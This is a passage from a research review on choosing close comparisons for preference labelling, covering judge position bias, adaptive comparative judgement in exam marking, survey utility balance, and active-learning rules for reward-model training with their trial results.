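| Position preference of 2, order not recorded | 0.044 | 0.087 |

If the developer does not record the order in which each pair was shown, a tie becomes half as informative as a gap of 3. The judge then appears to have a higher noise scale on close pairs, even though its position preference is the same on every pair. Recording the order and estimating the preference raises the information at a tie from 0.044 to 0.105. This makes a tie about as informative as a gap of 3, but it is still less than half of what an unbiased judge would provide. These figures assume a strong preference of 2, and weaker preferences lose less information. The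 same calculation applies to people who favour one position.

AI judges can also share a bias unrelated to order. In the short-story study, several Llama and Qwen models scored each story separately. On the earlier stories, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.64. On the new pairs, they favoured the reasoning model 98.3 percent of the time, while readers gave it 55.2 percent of their votes.

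A fixed bias could make the AI judges diverge from readers on the new stories if those stories were closer in quality than the old ones. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because they also favoured the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs from DeepSeek's models, where sentence length barely differed. The smaller quality gap may not be the only reason for the divergence either, since the new stories came from different models than the old ones.

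An AI judge can look very accurate for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the intended order of the legal outputs in 89.0 percent of comparisons, compared with 66.9 percent for the lawyers. Always choosing the longer output would have scored 99.3 percent, so the result does not show that the model judged quality better than the lawyers did.

### Whether error rises faster than the Bradley-Terry model predicts

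Most of the declines in agreement could occur even if raters made no extra errors on close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two independent raters agree 50 percent of the time at a tie, 61 percent at a quality gap of 1, 79 percent at a gap of 2 and 91 percent at a gap of 3. Agreement fell from 73 percent for the most distinct systems to 55 percent for the best research systems. Leaving ties aside, a fall in the typical gap from 1.7 to 0.7 would be enough to produce that drop.

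Detecting extra error requires information about the gaps from a source other than the same votes. In the rectangle experiment described earlier, the researchers could measure the areas. With text, a developer can compare at least three outputs with one another and check whether the estimated reward gaps add up. If A leads B by 0.6 and B leads C by 0.5, A must lead C by 1.1. If raters are noisier on the two close pairs, those gaps will look too small, and A will beat C more often than their sum predicts.

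The legal comparisons allow a rough version of this test. Before the length reversal, the returning lawyers chose the excellent output over the intermediate one 74.4 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.07. If the three levels are evenly spaced, the gap between excellent and good is half that, and the excellent output should win 63 percent of the time. It won 64.2 percent of the time, so these comparisons show no sign of extra error on the closer pair.

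The test is too weak to settle the question. With 120 judgements on the closer pair, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Doubling the noise scale would lower the expected win rate to 57 percent, which is still within that margin. Yet in the earlier calculations, a 13 percent increase in the noise scale can cancel a tie's advantage over a gap of 1. The levels are also only assumed to be evenly spaced, and they average over outputs whose individual gaps vary.

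The full 1,530 comparisons cover all three pairs of levels, so researchers could use them to check whether the gaps add up without assuming that the gaps are equal. That check would still not cover the closest pairs, because a 64 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.6. At a gap of 0.1, where the models of rater error differ most in the Fisher information they imply, none of these studies can distinguish extra noise from the near-even votes that the Bradley-Terry model already predicts.

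## Surveys and exam marking that deliberately used close comparisons

Market researchers and examiners have deliberately used close comparisons, for the same statistical reason that some active-learning methods select them. Their experience gives some idea of what happens when people have to answer many such questions.

### Utility balance in surveys

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe options by their features and ask people which they would choose. They use the answers to estimate how much weight people give each feature. Utility balance means offering options with nearly equal overall appeal, such as a cheap phone with a short battery life and an expensive one with a long battery life. A question like this is called a trade-off pair.

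Survey designers traditionally assumed that every weight was zero, which makes every question look balanced. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, argued that a reasonable guess at the weights lets designers avoid lopsided questions, such as one where the cheaper phone also has the better battery.

Survey designers can create close comparisons by swapping features between options, or by relabelling the levels of a feature throughout the survey. They also have to consider three other goals. Features should vary independently, each level should appear equally often, and the options in a question should share as few levels as possible.

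Huber and Zwerina applied their method to five survey designs and found that it reduced the respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50 percent. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the assumed weights were badly wrong. The 92 percent rule from transport research applies to estimating a single weight, so it is consistent with this finding.

The savings also depend on people answering balanced questions as consistently as other questions. The number of respondents needed rises roughly with the square of the noise scale, so a 5 percent increase in the noise scale would cancel a 10 percent saving, and an increase of about 41 percent would cancel a 50 percent saving.

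### How people answered efficient questions

In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (2008), Louviere, Islam and colleagues tested whether statistically efficient questions make people less consistent. They ran 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of features and how far apart the levels were. Respondents became less consistent as statistical efficiency rose, regardless of the number of features. The relationship remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences in people's preferences, so those differences did not fully explain the inconsistency.

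Efficient questions can involve large trade-offs as well as a small gap in overall appeal, and the noise may come from the trade-offs, as in the earlier experiments with rectangles and lotteries. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of the small gap.

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, examined how the complexity of questions affects consistency. Jonker et al., in *Health Economics*, cite both papers to support the broader claim that more efficient questions typically cause confusion, fatigue and inconsistency, and make people more likely to take shortcuts or abandon the survey.

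Researchers studying end-of-life care found signs of such shortcuts when they gave 525 people two sets of questions. The first set had eight highly efficient questions that used only the best and worst levels of each feature. Sixty percent of people answered all eight based on a single feature, most often by choosing the cheapest care plan. The second set had four less efficient questions that required fewer trade-offs. In that set, a third of the people who had relied on one feature, about 105, departed from that rule at least once.

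Random slips cannot explain all of these departures. If 60 percent of people answer eight questions without a slip, and the slip rate stays the same, at least 77 percent of those people should answer another four without one. Slips would then explain departures by at most 23 percent of that group, but the researchers observed departures by a third.

But some of these people may have weighed every feature in both sets. In the first set, the difference in cost was always as large as possible and could have outweighed everything else. The second set included intermediate levels, so the difference in cost was sometimes smaller and might not have outweighed the other features. For someone who cared mainly about cost, the first set contained no near ties, even though the design was fully efficient under the assumption that all weights were zero.

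The more efficient questions also produced smaller estimated weights, which could mean weaker preferences or noisier choices. The Leeds parking trial showed the same pattern, although part of the statistical gain remained despite the added noise. Its redesigned questions were deliberately lopsided, so the result does not show that any gain would remain at a near tie.

Some surveys use a person's earlier answers to choose the next balanced question. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* proves, for a simple case with two features at two levels each, that choosing questions this way biases the estimated weights upwards, and biases small weights proportionally more than large ones. For example, if true weights of 10 and 100 came out as 15 and 110, the more important feature would appear to matter about 7 times as much as the other instead of 10 times. Fixing all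 the questions in advance avoids this bias.

### Adaptive comparative judgement

Exam researchers ran into a related problem when they used earlier judgements to choose later comparisons. In comparative judgement, examiners compare pieces of student work in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece. Alastair Pollitt, who promoted the method at Cambridge Assessment, noted that a strict examiner and a lenient one can disagree about whether two essays are good but still agree on which is better.

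*The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, by Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, cites a meta-analysis which found that comparative judgement needs at least 14 comparisons per piece to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 37 to reach 0.90. Pollitt developed adaptive comparative judgement to reduce this number by pairing pieces of similar estimated quality.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round, then matched portfolios with the same number of wins for three rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it re-estimated each portfolio's quality after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the better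 portfolio should win about two times in three. Such a pair provides 90 percent as much information as an exact tie, and the judges found the choices manageable.

After 17 rounds, the reported reliability was 0.95, which is very high for a school exam. The statistic, called scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores)

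In the trial, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times the typical error, so the reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

A smaller error raises this statistic, but so does an exaggerated spread of scores. If the typical error is 0.8, doubling the scores' standard deviation from 1.5 to 3 raises the reported reliability from 0.72 to 0.93, even if the examiners judged no better.

### High reliability from random choices

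*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can cause this kind of inflation. It reported reliability values above 0.8 even from random data, which contained no real differences to detect.

If 100 essays were equally good and judges decided each comparison by tossing a coin, about six essays would win every comparison in the first four rounds by luck. With random pairing, those six would then face ordinary opponents, win about half the time and drift back towards the average.

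Adaptive pairing mostly matches the lucky essays with one another. They win about half of these comparisons, which appears to justify their high ratings because their opponents are also highly rated. The later comparisons therefore do little to correct the group's early lead. They still reduce the calculated standard errors, because close comparisons count as highly informative in the Bradley-Terry model. Verhavert and colleagues explain that adaptive pairing makes examiners less likely to produce evidence contradicting the early estimates.

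Adaptive pairing can exaggerate the differences between items even when judges are careful. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated adaptive pairing with judges who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using 100 items and 20 comparisons per item. Most of the standard methods they tested still exaggerated the differences. A given set of choices produces the same estimates whether the pairs were random or adaptive, but adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of choices more likely.

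Pollitt objected that simulations like Bramley's did not represent real marking. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore tested the method on English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Two groups of examiners judged the same 150 essays, one using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. The adaptive group also compared nearly every pair from a subset of 20 essays, which let the researchers measure how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. The table gives the final results.

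| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 18 | 16 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Reported reliability | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Reliability after correcting for the stretched scale | 0.84 | not applicable |
| Standard deviation of the estimated scores | 4.65 | 1.77 |

Even the corrected figure suggests that adaptive pairing was more efficient. Under the reliability formula, raising reliability from 0.72 to 0.84 with random pairs would take about twice as many comparisons. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with an outside standard, the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and for other essays by the same students.

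When Hamilton and Tawn combined all the comparisons, the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.52. An essay one standard deviation better than another would win 82 percent of the time at that spread, and 99 percent of the time at the adaptive estimate of 4.65.

Much of this exaggeration came from how the researchers estimated the scores. Hamilton and Tawn added an imaginary half win and half loss for each essay, spread evenly over its comparisons with all the others. This reduced the standard deviation for the adaptive data from 4.60 to 1.43, close to the 1.24 that the same correction gave for the combined data. They chose the strength of the correction partly by looking at the results, and it appeared too strong for the random pairs.

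They also developed a correction that does not depend on choosing the right strength. It simulates the marking exercise many times from the estimated scores, including the selection of pairs. If the simulated scores are consistently more extreme than the scores that generated them, it subtracts the difference from the original estimates. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the bias from adaptive pairing and substantially reduced the average error. However, it requires the exact pairing rule, which was not available for the GCSE essays.

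### Changes to adaptive marking

The method's developers eventually accepted that the original software could inflate reliability. Kimbell writes that Digital Assess, the company behind the software, had seen a warning sign when two panels judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. If each ranking had been that reliable, and the panels had valued the same qualities, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Panels agreed more closely in two studies of mathematics work that used the same software, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and reported reliability of around 0.9.

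In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch used simulations to look for a better pairing rule. When judges discriminated well between pieces of work, adaptive pairing could reach the same true reliability as random pairing in 10 fewer rounds, but when judges were inconsistent, adaptive pairing inflated the reported reliability. They recommended replacing the original gap of 0.67 with a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5, which gives up much of the theoretical advantage of close pairs.

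| Gap in estimated quality | Chance that the better piece wins | Information compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% |

They also recommended at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 and 12 for a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation, but he asked, "is adaptivity worth it?" Random pairing avoids the problem but requires more comparisons. Kimbell replied that developers can adjust how adaptive a system is to keep some of the efficiency while limiting the bias.

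RM, which acquired the algorithm and adopted the recommendations, now says that the problem has been addressed. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than a hundred comparative judgement datasets. It advises users to plan for about 10 comparisons per piece and, for high-stakes decisions, to add more if the reliability is below 0.8. But 10 comparisons is fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended before trusting the statistic. A reliability of 0.8 is also not a sufficient safeguard on its own, since Bramley and Wheadon's simulations produced higher values from random data.

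A separate check on the examiners would be more convincing. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe split-halves reliability as a common alternative to scale separation reliability. Split-halves reliability measures how well the scores from two groups of judges agree.

Verhavert and colleagues propose another way to keep the efficiency of close pairs. Examiners first score a reference set of essays using mostly random comparisons, and the researchers then hold those scores constant. Examiners compare each new essay with reference essays of similar estimated quality. An essay that wins an early comparison by luck can still be matched with better essays, but their scores no longer rise with its own. In a real assessment and in simulations, this method needed fewer comparisons without losing accuracy or stretching the scale.

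### Close comparisons of long texts

*Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) tested the current version of the software on 107 law exam papers from a Norwegian university. Nine examiners each made 90 comparisons, so each paper appeared in about 15 comparisons. The tax law papers were typically 3,500 to 4,000 words long, and the climate law papers ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 words.

The reported reliability was 0.85 to 0.89. More than 90 percent of the resulting grades were within one grade of those from conventional marking, but fewer than half matched exactly. Part of the mismatch may have come from how course coordinators divided the rankings into grades, and conventional marks are also an imperfect standard.

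When experts reviewed papers on which the two methods disagreed, they found that the comparisons often favoured clear structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning. The examiners' comments and short decision times were consistent with this finding. If examiners share this preference, it can make the ranking more reliable but less valid. But the study had no group with random pairs, so the preference may have come from comparing long papers quickly rather than from comparing papers of similar quality.

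Comparisons also take longer when the texts are long. Egelandsdal and Færstad describe an earlier study in which five science teachers took 14 hours to compare 154 short answers, while conventional marking took 3 hours. With papers of several thousand words, better pairing has to save enough time to make up for a lot of reading.

The survey results are harder to apply to long texts. Survey designers can list every feature and set its level, but a reader has to find the differences between two essays and decide which ones matter, so the percentage savings that Huber and Zwerina calculated do not carry over. People may still simplify a difficult comparison by relying on one feature that stands out.

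The inflation of reliability carries over more directly because it depends on how items are paired and scored, whatever the judges are comparing. It can arise whenever each text gets its own score from a few comparisons and those same comparisons determine which texts it is compared with next. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, the risk was greatest when judges were inconsistent, as readers often are with long texts of similar quality.

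## How active learning selects comparisons and how its selections perform

A reward model calculates an output's score from its features, whereas adaptive marking software gives each essay its own score. A label on one pair therefore also improves the reward model's predictions for other pairs, but the developer still has to choose the next pairs using estimates that may be wrong. Some selection rules select pairs with a small estimated gap between their scores, some select pairs with a large gap, and others select pairs whose estimated gap could easily be wrong.

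### Which pairs the rules select

Suppose that a reward model has scored four answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.0 to 3.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.7 to −1.3 |

The main rules would usually send these pairs to a rater:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Rules that usually select it |
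|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | Entropy sampling, double Thompson sampling, MaxMinLCB |
| B and C | 88% | InfoMax, remaining uncertainty, expected information gain |
| A and D | 99% | Maximum difference, double reversed Thompson sampling, DeltaUCB |

Entropy sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, selects the pairs with the highest values of −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This value peaks when p is 50 percent, so the rule selects the pairs with predictions closest to 50 percent, as Shen and colleagues note. It does not account for the precision of either reward estimate.

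Dueling-bandit rules also lead to A and B, but for a different reason. They are designed to find the best option by repeatedly choosing two to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested two of these rules that tend to pair strong answers. Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again to find an opponent. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating its toughest opponent, then pairs it with that opponent.

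The same researchers also introduced two rules for selecting pairs with large gaps in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the best answer from one random draw and the worst from another. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest difference between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's. Both rules build on a 2025 hypothesis that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either answer is. Maximum difference sampling, described earlier, uses only the estimated rewards.

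B and C are the most informative pair for correcting the model's estimates, because C could be nearly as bad as D or slightly better than B. InfoMax selects the pair with the widest range of plausible winning probabilities. B's chance of beating C could be from 43 to 99 percent, while A's chance of beating B is between 45 and 65 percent.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near ties are worth labelling because they are the most ambiguous pairs. Their rule selects the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which is the margin of error on the gap (the sum of the two answers' margins) minus the size of the estimated gap. This is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 for B and C and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for A and B, so the rule chooses B and C over A and B, even though A and B have the smaller estimated gap. Once a pair's remaining uncertainty falls below zero, the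 estimate is precise enough to identify the better answer, and the rule stops selecting that pair.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a rule that uses only the margins of error needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to find every winner, while theirs needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. Their rule saves labels because it stops selecting the clear pairs once their winners are settled. About half of the 200 labels still go to the near tie, because ranking it wrongly counts as much as ranking a clear pair wrongly. A developer who cares about the reward lost to mistakes might not collect those labels.

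### Why a 50 percent prediction is ambiguous

A developer can learn more about a 50 percent prediction by training several reward models from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this method to select the clips on which their models' predictions varied most.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) turns this comparison into an expected information gain, which is the mutual information introduced earlier. If H is entropy in bits, then

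information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The table applies the formula to two equally credible models.

| Model 1's prediction for A | Model 2's prediction for A | Average | Entropy of the average | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
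| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |

Entropy sampling treats the top three pairs as equally useful. But if Model 1 predicts a 90 percent chance that A wins and Model 2 predicts 10 percent, a vote for A makes Model 1 nine times as likely to be right as Model 2. If both predict 50 percent, either vote fits both models equally well, so the label doesn't help choose between them. A pair with an average prediction of 70 percent can therefore be more useful than one at 50 percent.

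The same holds for the four answers above. If each plausible range extends two standard deviations on either side of the estimate, a label comparing B and C provides about 0.09 bits of information, and a label comparing A and B provides about 0.004 bits.

The subtraction in the formula represents the rater's own uncertainty. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Biyik, Palan and colleagues (2019) used this idea to choose questions for people teaching robots. They pointed out that selecting questions only because the robot cannot predict the answers ignores how hard those questions are for people. In simulations and a user study, their method produced easier questions and faster learning.

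The calculation depends on an accurate model of the rater. If raters reverse 20 percent of their labels, predictions of 90 and 10 percent become 74 and 26 percent, and the expected gain falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. If judgements are noisier on close pairs and the formula omits this, it will overvalue those pairs.

Models can also agree because none of them has learned anything about the preferences yet. At the start of DPO training, for example, every model predicts 50 percent for every pair, so the expected information gain is always zero. Disagreement can guide the choice of pairs only after the models have learned different things.

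Expected information gain can also lead to repetitive batches. It scores each pair as if the developer will update the model after every label, but in practice developers send raters many pairs at once, and the highest-scoring pairs may all address the same gap in the model's knowledge. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute an earlier study's finding that BALD had no benefit over random selection to this redundancy and to poor uncertainty estimates. Their own rule adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected.

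D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, accounts for overlap more directly. If M is the information matrix so far and z is the difference between two outputs' features, labelling the pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z

The term zᵀM⁻¹z is the squared standard error of the pair's estimated gap. It is small if earlier labels already cover similar differences. It is also small for near-duplicate pairs, even though p(1 − p) peaks when the prediction is 50 percent. A pair predicted at 90 percent scores as high as one at 50 percent if the standard error of its gap is 1.7 times as large.

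In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues use a similar rule to rank items. They score each pair by p(1 − p) times the standard error of the gap, which is approximately the standard error of the predicted winning probability, p. This score favours close predictions more strongly than D-optimal design does. For a pair predicted at 90 percent to score the same as one at 50 percent, the standard error of its gap must be 2.8 times as large.

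### Trials with reward models as raters

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using prompts from HH-RLHF and answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models, rather than human raters, labeled the pairs. In each round, a method selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, and the researchers retrained their own reward model on all the labels so far. They then used the existing reward models to judge how well it ranked 500 answers to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

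With D-optimal selection, the model learned more from the same number of labels than with entropy sampling, maximum difference sampling or the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. This fits the theory that a predicted near-tie is useful only if the outputs also differ in ways the model hasn't yet learned about. No person judged the close pairs, so the trial leaves out any extra difficulty that people have with them.

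Entropy sampling improved the most when the researchers allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This may be because two answers to the same prompt with similar predicted rewards are often near-duplicates, while answers to different prompts can have similar rewards and very different features. The researchers did not test this explanation. People might find it harder to compare answers to different prompts, a difficulty that would not affect a reward model.

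### Trials with AI judges

Melikidze and colleagues used a wider range of answers. For each prompt in the UltraFeedback collection, they generated answers with 30 language models, and each rule selected one pair. An AI judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average was labeled the preferred one. They used these labels to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

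The table shows the gains over the untrained starting models, which scored 0.506 on average across four language-model benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The researchers treated differences below 0.008 on the language-model average and below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as too small to count.

| Rule | Typical pair | Language model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
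| Double Thompson sampling | Two strong answers | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Two strong answers | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A strong and a weak answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | A strong and a weak answer | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from one large and one small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

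For the language model, random selection achieved less than 40 percent of the gain from the two large-gap rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB. These rules also did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. For the reward model, random selection achieved 82 to 89 percent of the gain from these rules. A rule's value therefore depends a good deal on whether the developer will use the labels to train a language model or a reward model.

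More than half of the advantage of double reversed Thompson sampling over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark meant to reflect human preferences. The improvement there was 0.259, compared with 0.077 for random pairs. The gap was smaller on grade-school maths, where the improvements were 0.055 and 0.024 respectively.

DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a version with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model gives the better answer. This produced the best language model but by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, which fits the earlier finding that wide gaps in quality alone do not let a reward model generalize.

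Rules that pair strong answers did worse than random selection for both kinds of model. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that comparisons between similarly strong answers give a noisier training signal. These rules also leave out weak answers, so the model gets fewer examples of what to avoid. The trial cannot separate these effects because the researchers did not compare, for example, pairs of strong answers with equally matched pairs of weak ones.

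Results with other training methods suggest that the labels on strong pairs had some value. When the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, the data from double Thompson sampling performed much better, although only in large quantities. The random pairs also performed better, while DeltaQwen's performance dropped sharply. Changing the training method should not have helped so much if bad labels were the whole problem.

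Choosing pairs with large gaps has not helped in every trial. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the language model generates new answers during training. The method first selects the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable. From those prompts, it selects the answer pairs with the largest gap in the rewards implied by DPO. The researchers call the method uncertainty-based, but it does not look for near ties.

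Across models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. However, it sometimes prevented a collapse in performance on general benchmarks. In one harmlessness test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, random selection reduced this performance by 9.6 points on average (standard deviation 15.9), while active selection left it almost unchanged.

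The two trials differ in several ways that could explain the results. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* ranged from weak to strong, so a selection rule could pick pairs with much wider gaps than random selection would. Oh and colleagues drew all their answers from one model at a time, which leaves less room for improvement if the answers are similar. They also tested only one active method.

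### Selecting pairs for biased judges

Entropy sampling did especially badly in Du and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment, described earlier, in which 17 AI judges with real biases supplied most of the labels. Each trial combined 256 to 1,024 AI labels with 32 to 512 human ones. The table shows averages across the judges and label budgets.

| Selection rule | Regret, in thousandths | Accuracy at predicting human choices |
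|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Design that accounts for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

With entropy sampling, the new labels made the model worse. A shared bias could cause this, since it changes more verdicts on close pairs than on clear ones. But random error in small samples may also have contributed, because training on the new human labels alone raised regret further, to 18.25.

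Another possible cause would apply even if the judges were unbiased. The reward model in this experiment had only two features for quality, and balanced pairs do not reveal the overall size of those features' weights. That size affects regret but not accuracy, which fell by only 0.7 points under entropy sampling. A model with thousands of features might be less affected.

### Trials with simulated raters

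Simulations let researchers vary rater noise while keeping the true ranking fixed. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons among 5 to 25 items whose true qualities had a spread of 15, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item. Before each comparison, they added random noise to both items, with a standard deviation between almost 0 and 10.

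Entropy sampling recovered the true ranking best at noise levels up to 5, but its lead shrank as noise increased, and at 10 a different rule overtook it. That rule estimates how each possible label would change the spread of the items' scores relative to their uncertainty, and selects the pair with the largest expected improvement. The researchers suggest that entropy sampling wastes comparisons on pairs whose outcomes are too noisy to help.

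The highest noise level may be the most realistic. If the qualities follow a normal distribution, two simulated judges would agree on a random pair about 86 percent of the time with noise of 5 and 74 percent with noise of 10. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement among people who label language-model outputs at 60 to 75 percent. But some of the disagreement among people reflects different tastes, which the simulation did not include.

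The simulation applied the same noise to every item, whatever it was compared with. The results therefore show that entropy sampling can lose its advantage even if raters have no special difficulty with close pairs, but the simulation did not test judgements that become noisier as the gap shrinks. In another test at a moderate noise level, replacing 30 percent of the outcomes with coin tosses, equivalent to a flip rate of 15 percent, had little effect on the rankings. This fits the earlier result that close pairs remain informative when the flip rate is constant.

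Zhao and Jun designed a simulation so that close pairs were a poor choice. Of its 100 pairs, 60 had gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09, and their outputs differed only 15 percent as much as those in the easier pairs. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these 40 pairs and did much worse than every other method at identifying the better output across the whole set.

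The selection failed because each of the 40 pairs consisted of near-duplicates. By the information formula, a label on one of these pairs carried only about 1/40 to 1/35 as much information as a label on an easier pair. The items in each pair also differed in nearly the same way, so repeated labels revealed little about the other features. Raters followed the Bradley-Terry model throughout, so rater error beyond that model did not contribute to the failure.

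### Trials with people's labels

Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on HH-RLHF, using the human choices already recorded in the dataset. They selected 50 pairs at a time and trained a linear reward model on features from a small Gemma model. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits of the data and scored each method by how often the reward model predicted human choices on pairs it had not seen.

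Their rule performed best throughout. D-optimal selection did well at first but improved slowly afterward, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the best method. The slow start is consistent with early predictions near 50 percent coming from an untrained model rather than from close pairs. The later recovery suggests that human labels on pairs with predictions near 50 percent can be useful, though the researchers did not measure how many of those pairs were near ties.

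They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher scores to the answers picked using the new rule than to those picked using any of the five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Melo and colleagues tested a selection rule on a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The rule combines variety in the prompts with disagreement, which they estimated using an ensemble of small networks on top of a language model. It needed about 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well. On a separate set of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, it needed about 68 percent fewer.

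This is good evidence that active selection can work with real human labels, but little evidence for selecting near ties. The measure of disagreement gives a low score to any pair for which all the networks predict 50 percent. The savings could come from avoiding such pairs, from choosing varied prompts or from both.

Bergström and colleagues tested their rule on four ordering tasks, three of which used comparisons by human annotators. It learned accurate orderings from fewer comparisons than other active methods, and handled new items better than methods that learn only a separate score for each item. The rule gives extra weight to comparisons the model predicts will be close, so the result shows that favoring them isn't always harmful when people do the judging. But the rule also requires the model to be uncertain about the gap, and the overall result doesn't show how much each part contributed.

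### Whether any trial isolates near ties

The trials differ so much in their raters and measures that their results cannot be combined into a single ranking of the rules.

| Trial | Who labelled | Simulated noise | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Existing reward models | No extra noise on close pairs | Ranking of answers and quality of the top choice |
| Melikidze and colleagues | An AI judge | None | Language-model and reward-model benchmarks |
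| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | None | Win rate and general ability |
| Du and colleagues | 17 AI judges and some people | None, but the judges had real biases | Regret and prediction of human choices |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues | Simulated judges | The same for every item | Recovery of the true ranking |
| Zhao and Jun, simulation | Simulated raters | Bradley-Terry noise | Share of pairs with a clear predicted winner |
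| Zhao and Jun, HH-RLHF | People | None | Prediction of human choices and quality of selected answers |
| Melo and colleagues | People | None | Prediction of human choices |
| Bergström and colleagues | People in three of four tasks | None in those three | Accuracy of the ordering |

None of these trials isolates near ties judged by people. In the trials with human labels, the rules selected pairs by their predicted probabilities or by the model's uncertainty, and a prediction near 50 percent does not show that the true gap is small. The trials with known true gaps used simulated raters. In the trials where the rules clearly differed in the gaps they selected, such as *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an AI judge supplied the labels, and the quality of the answers changed along with the gaps.

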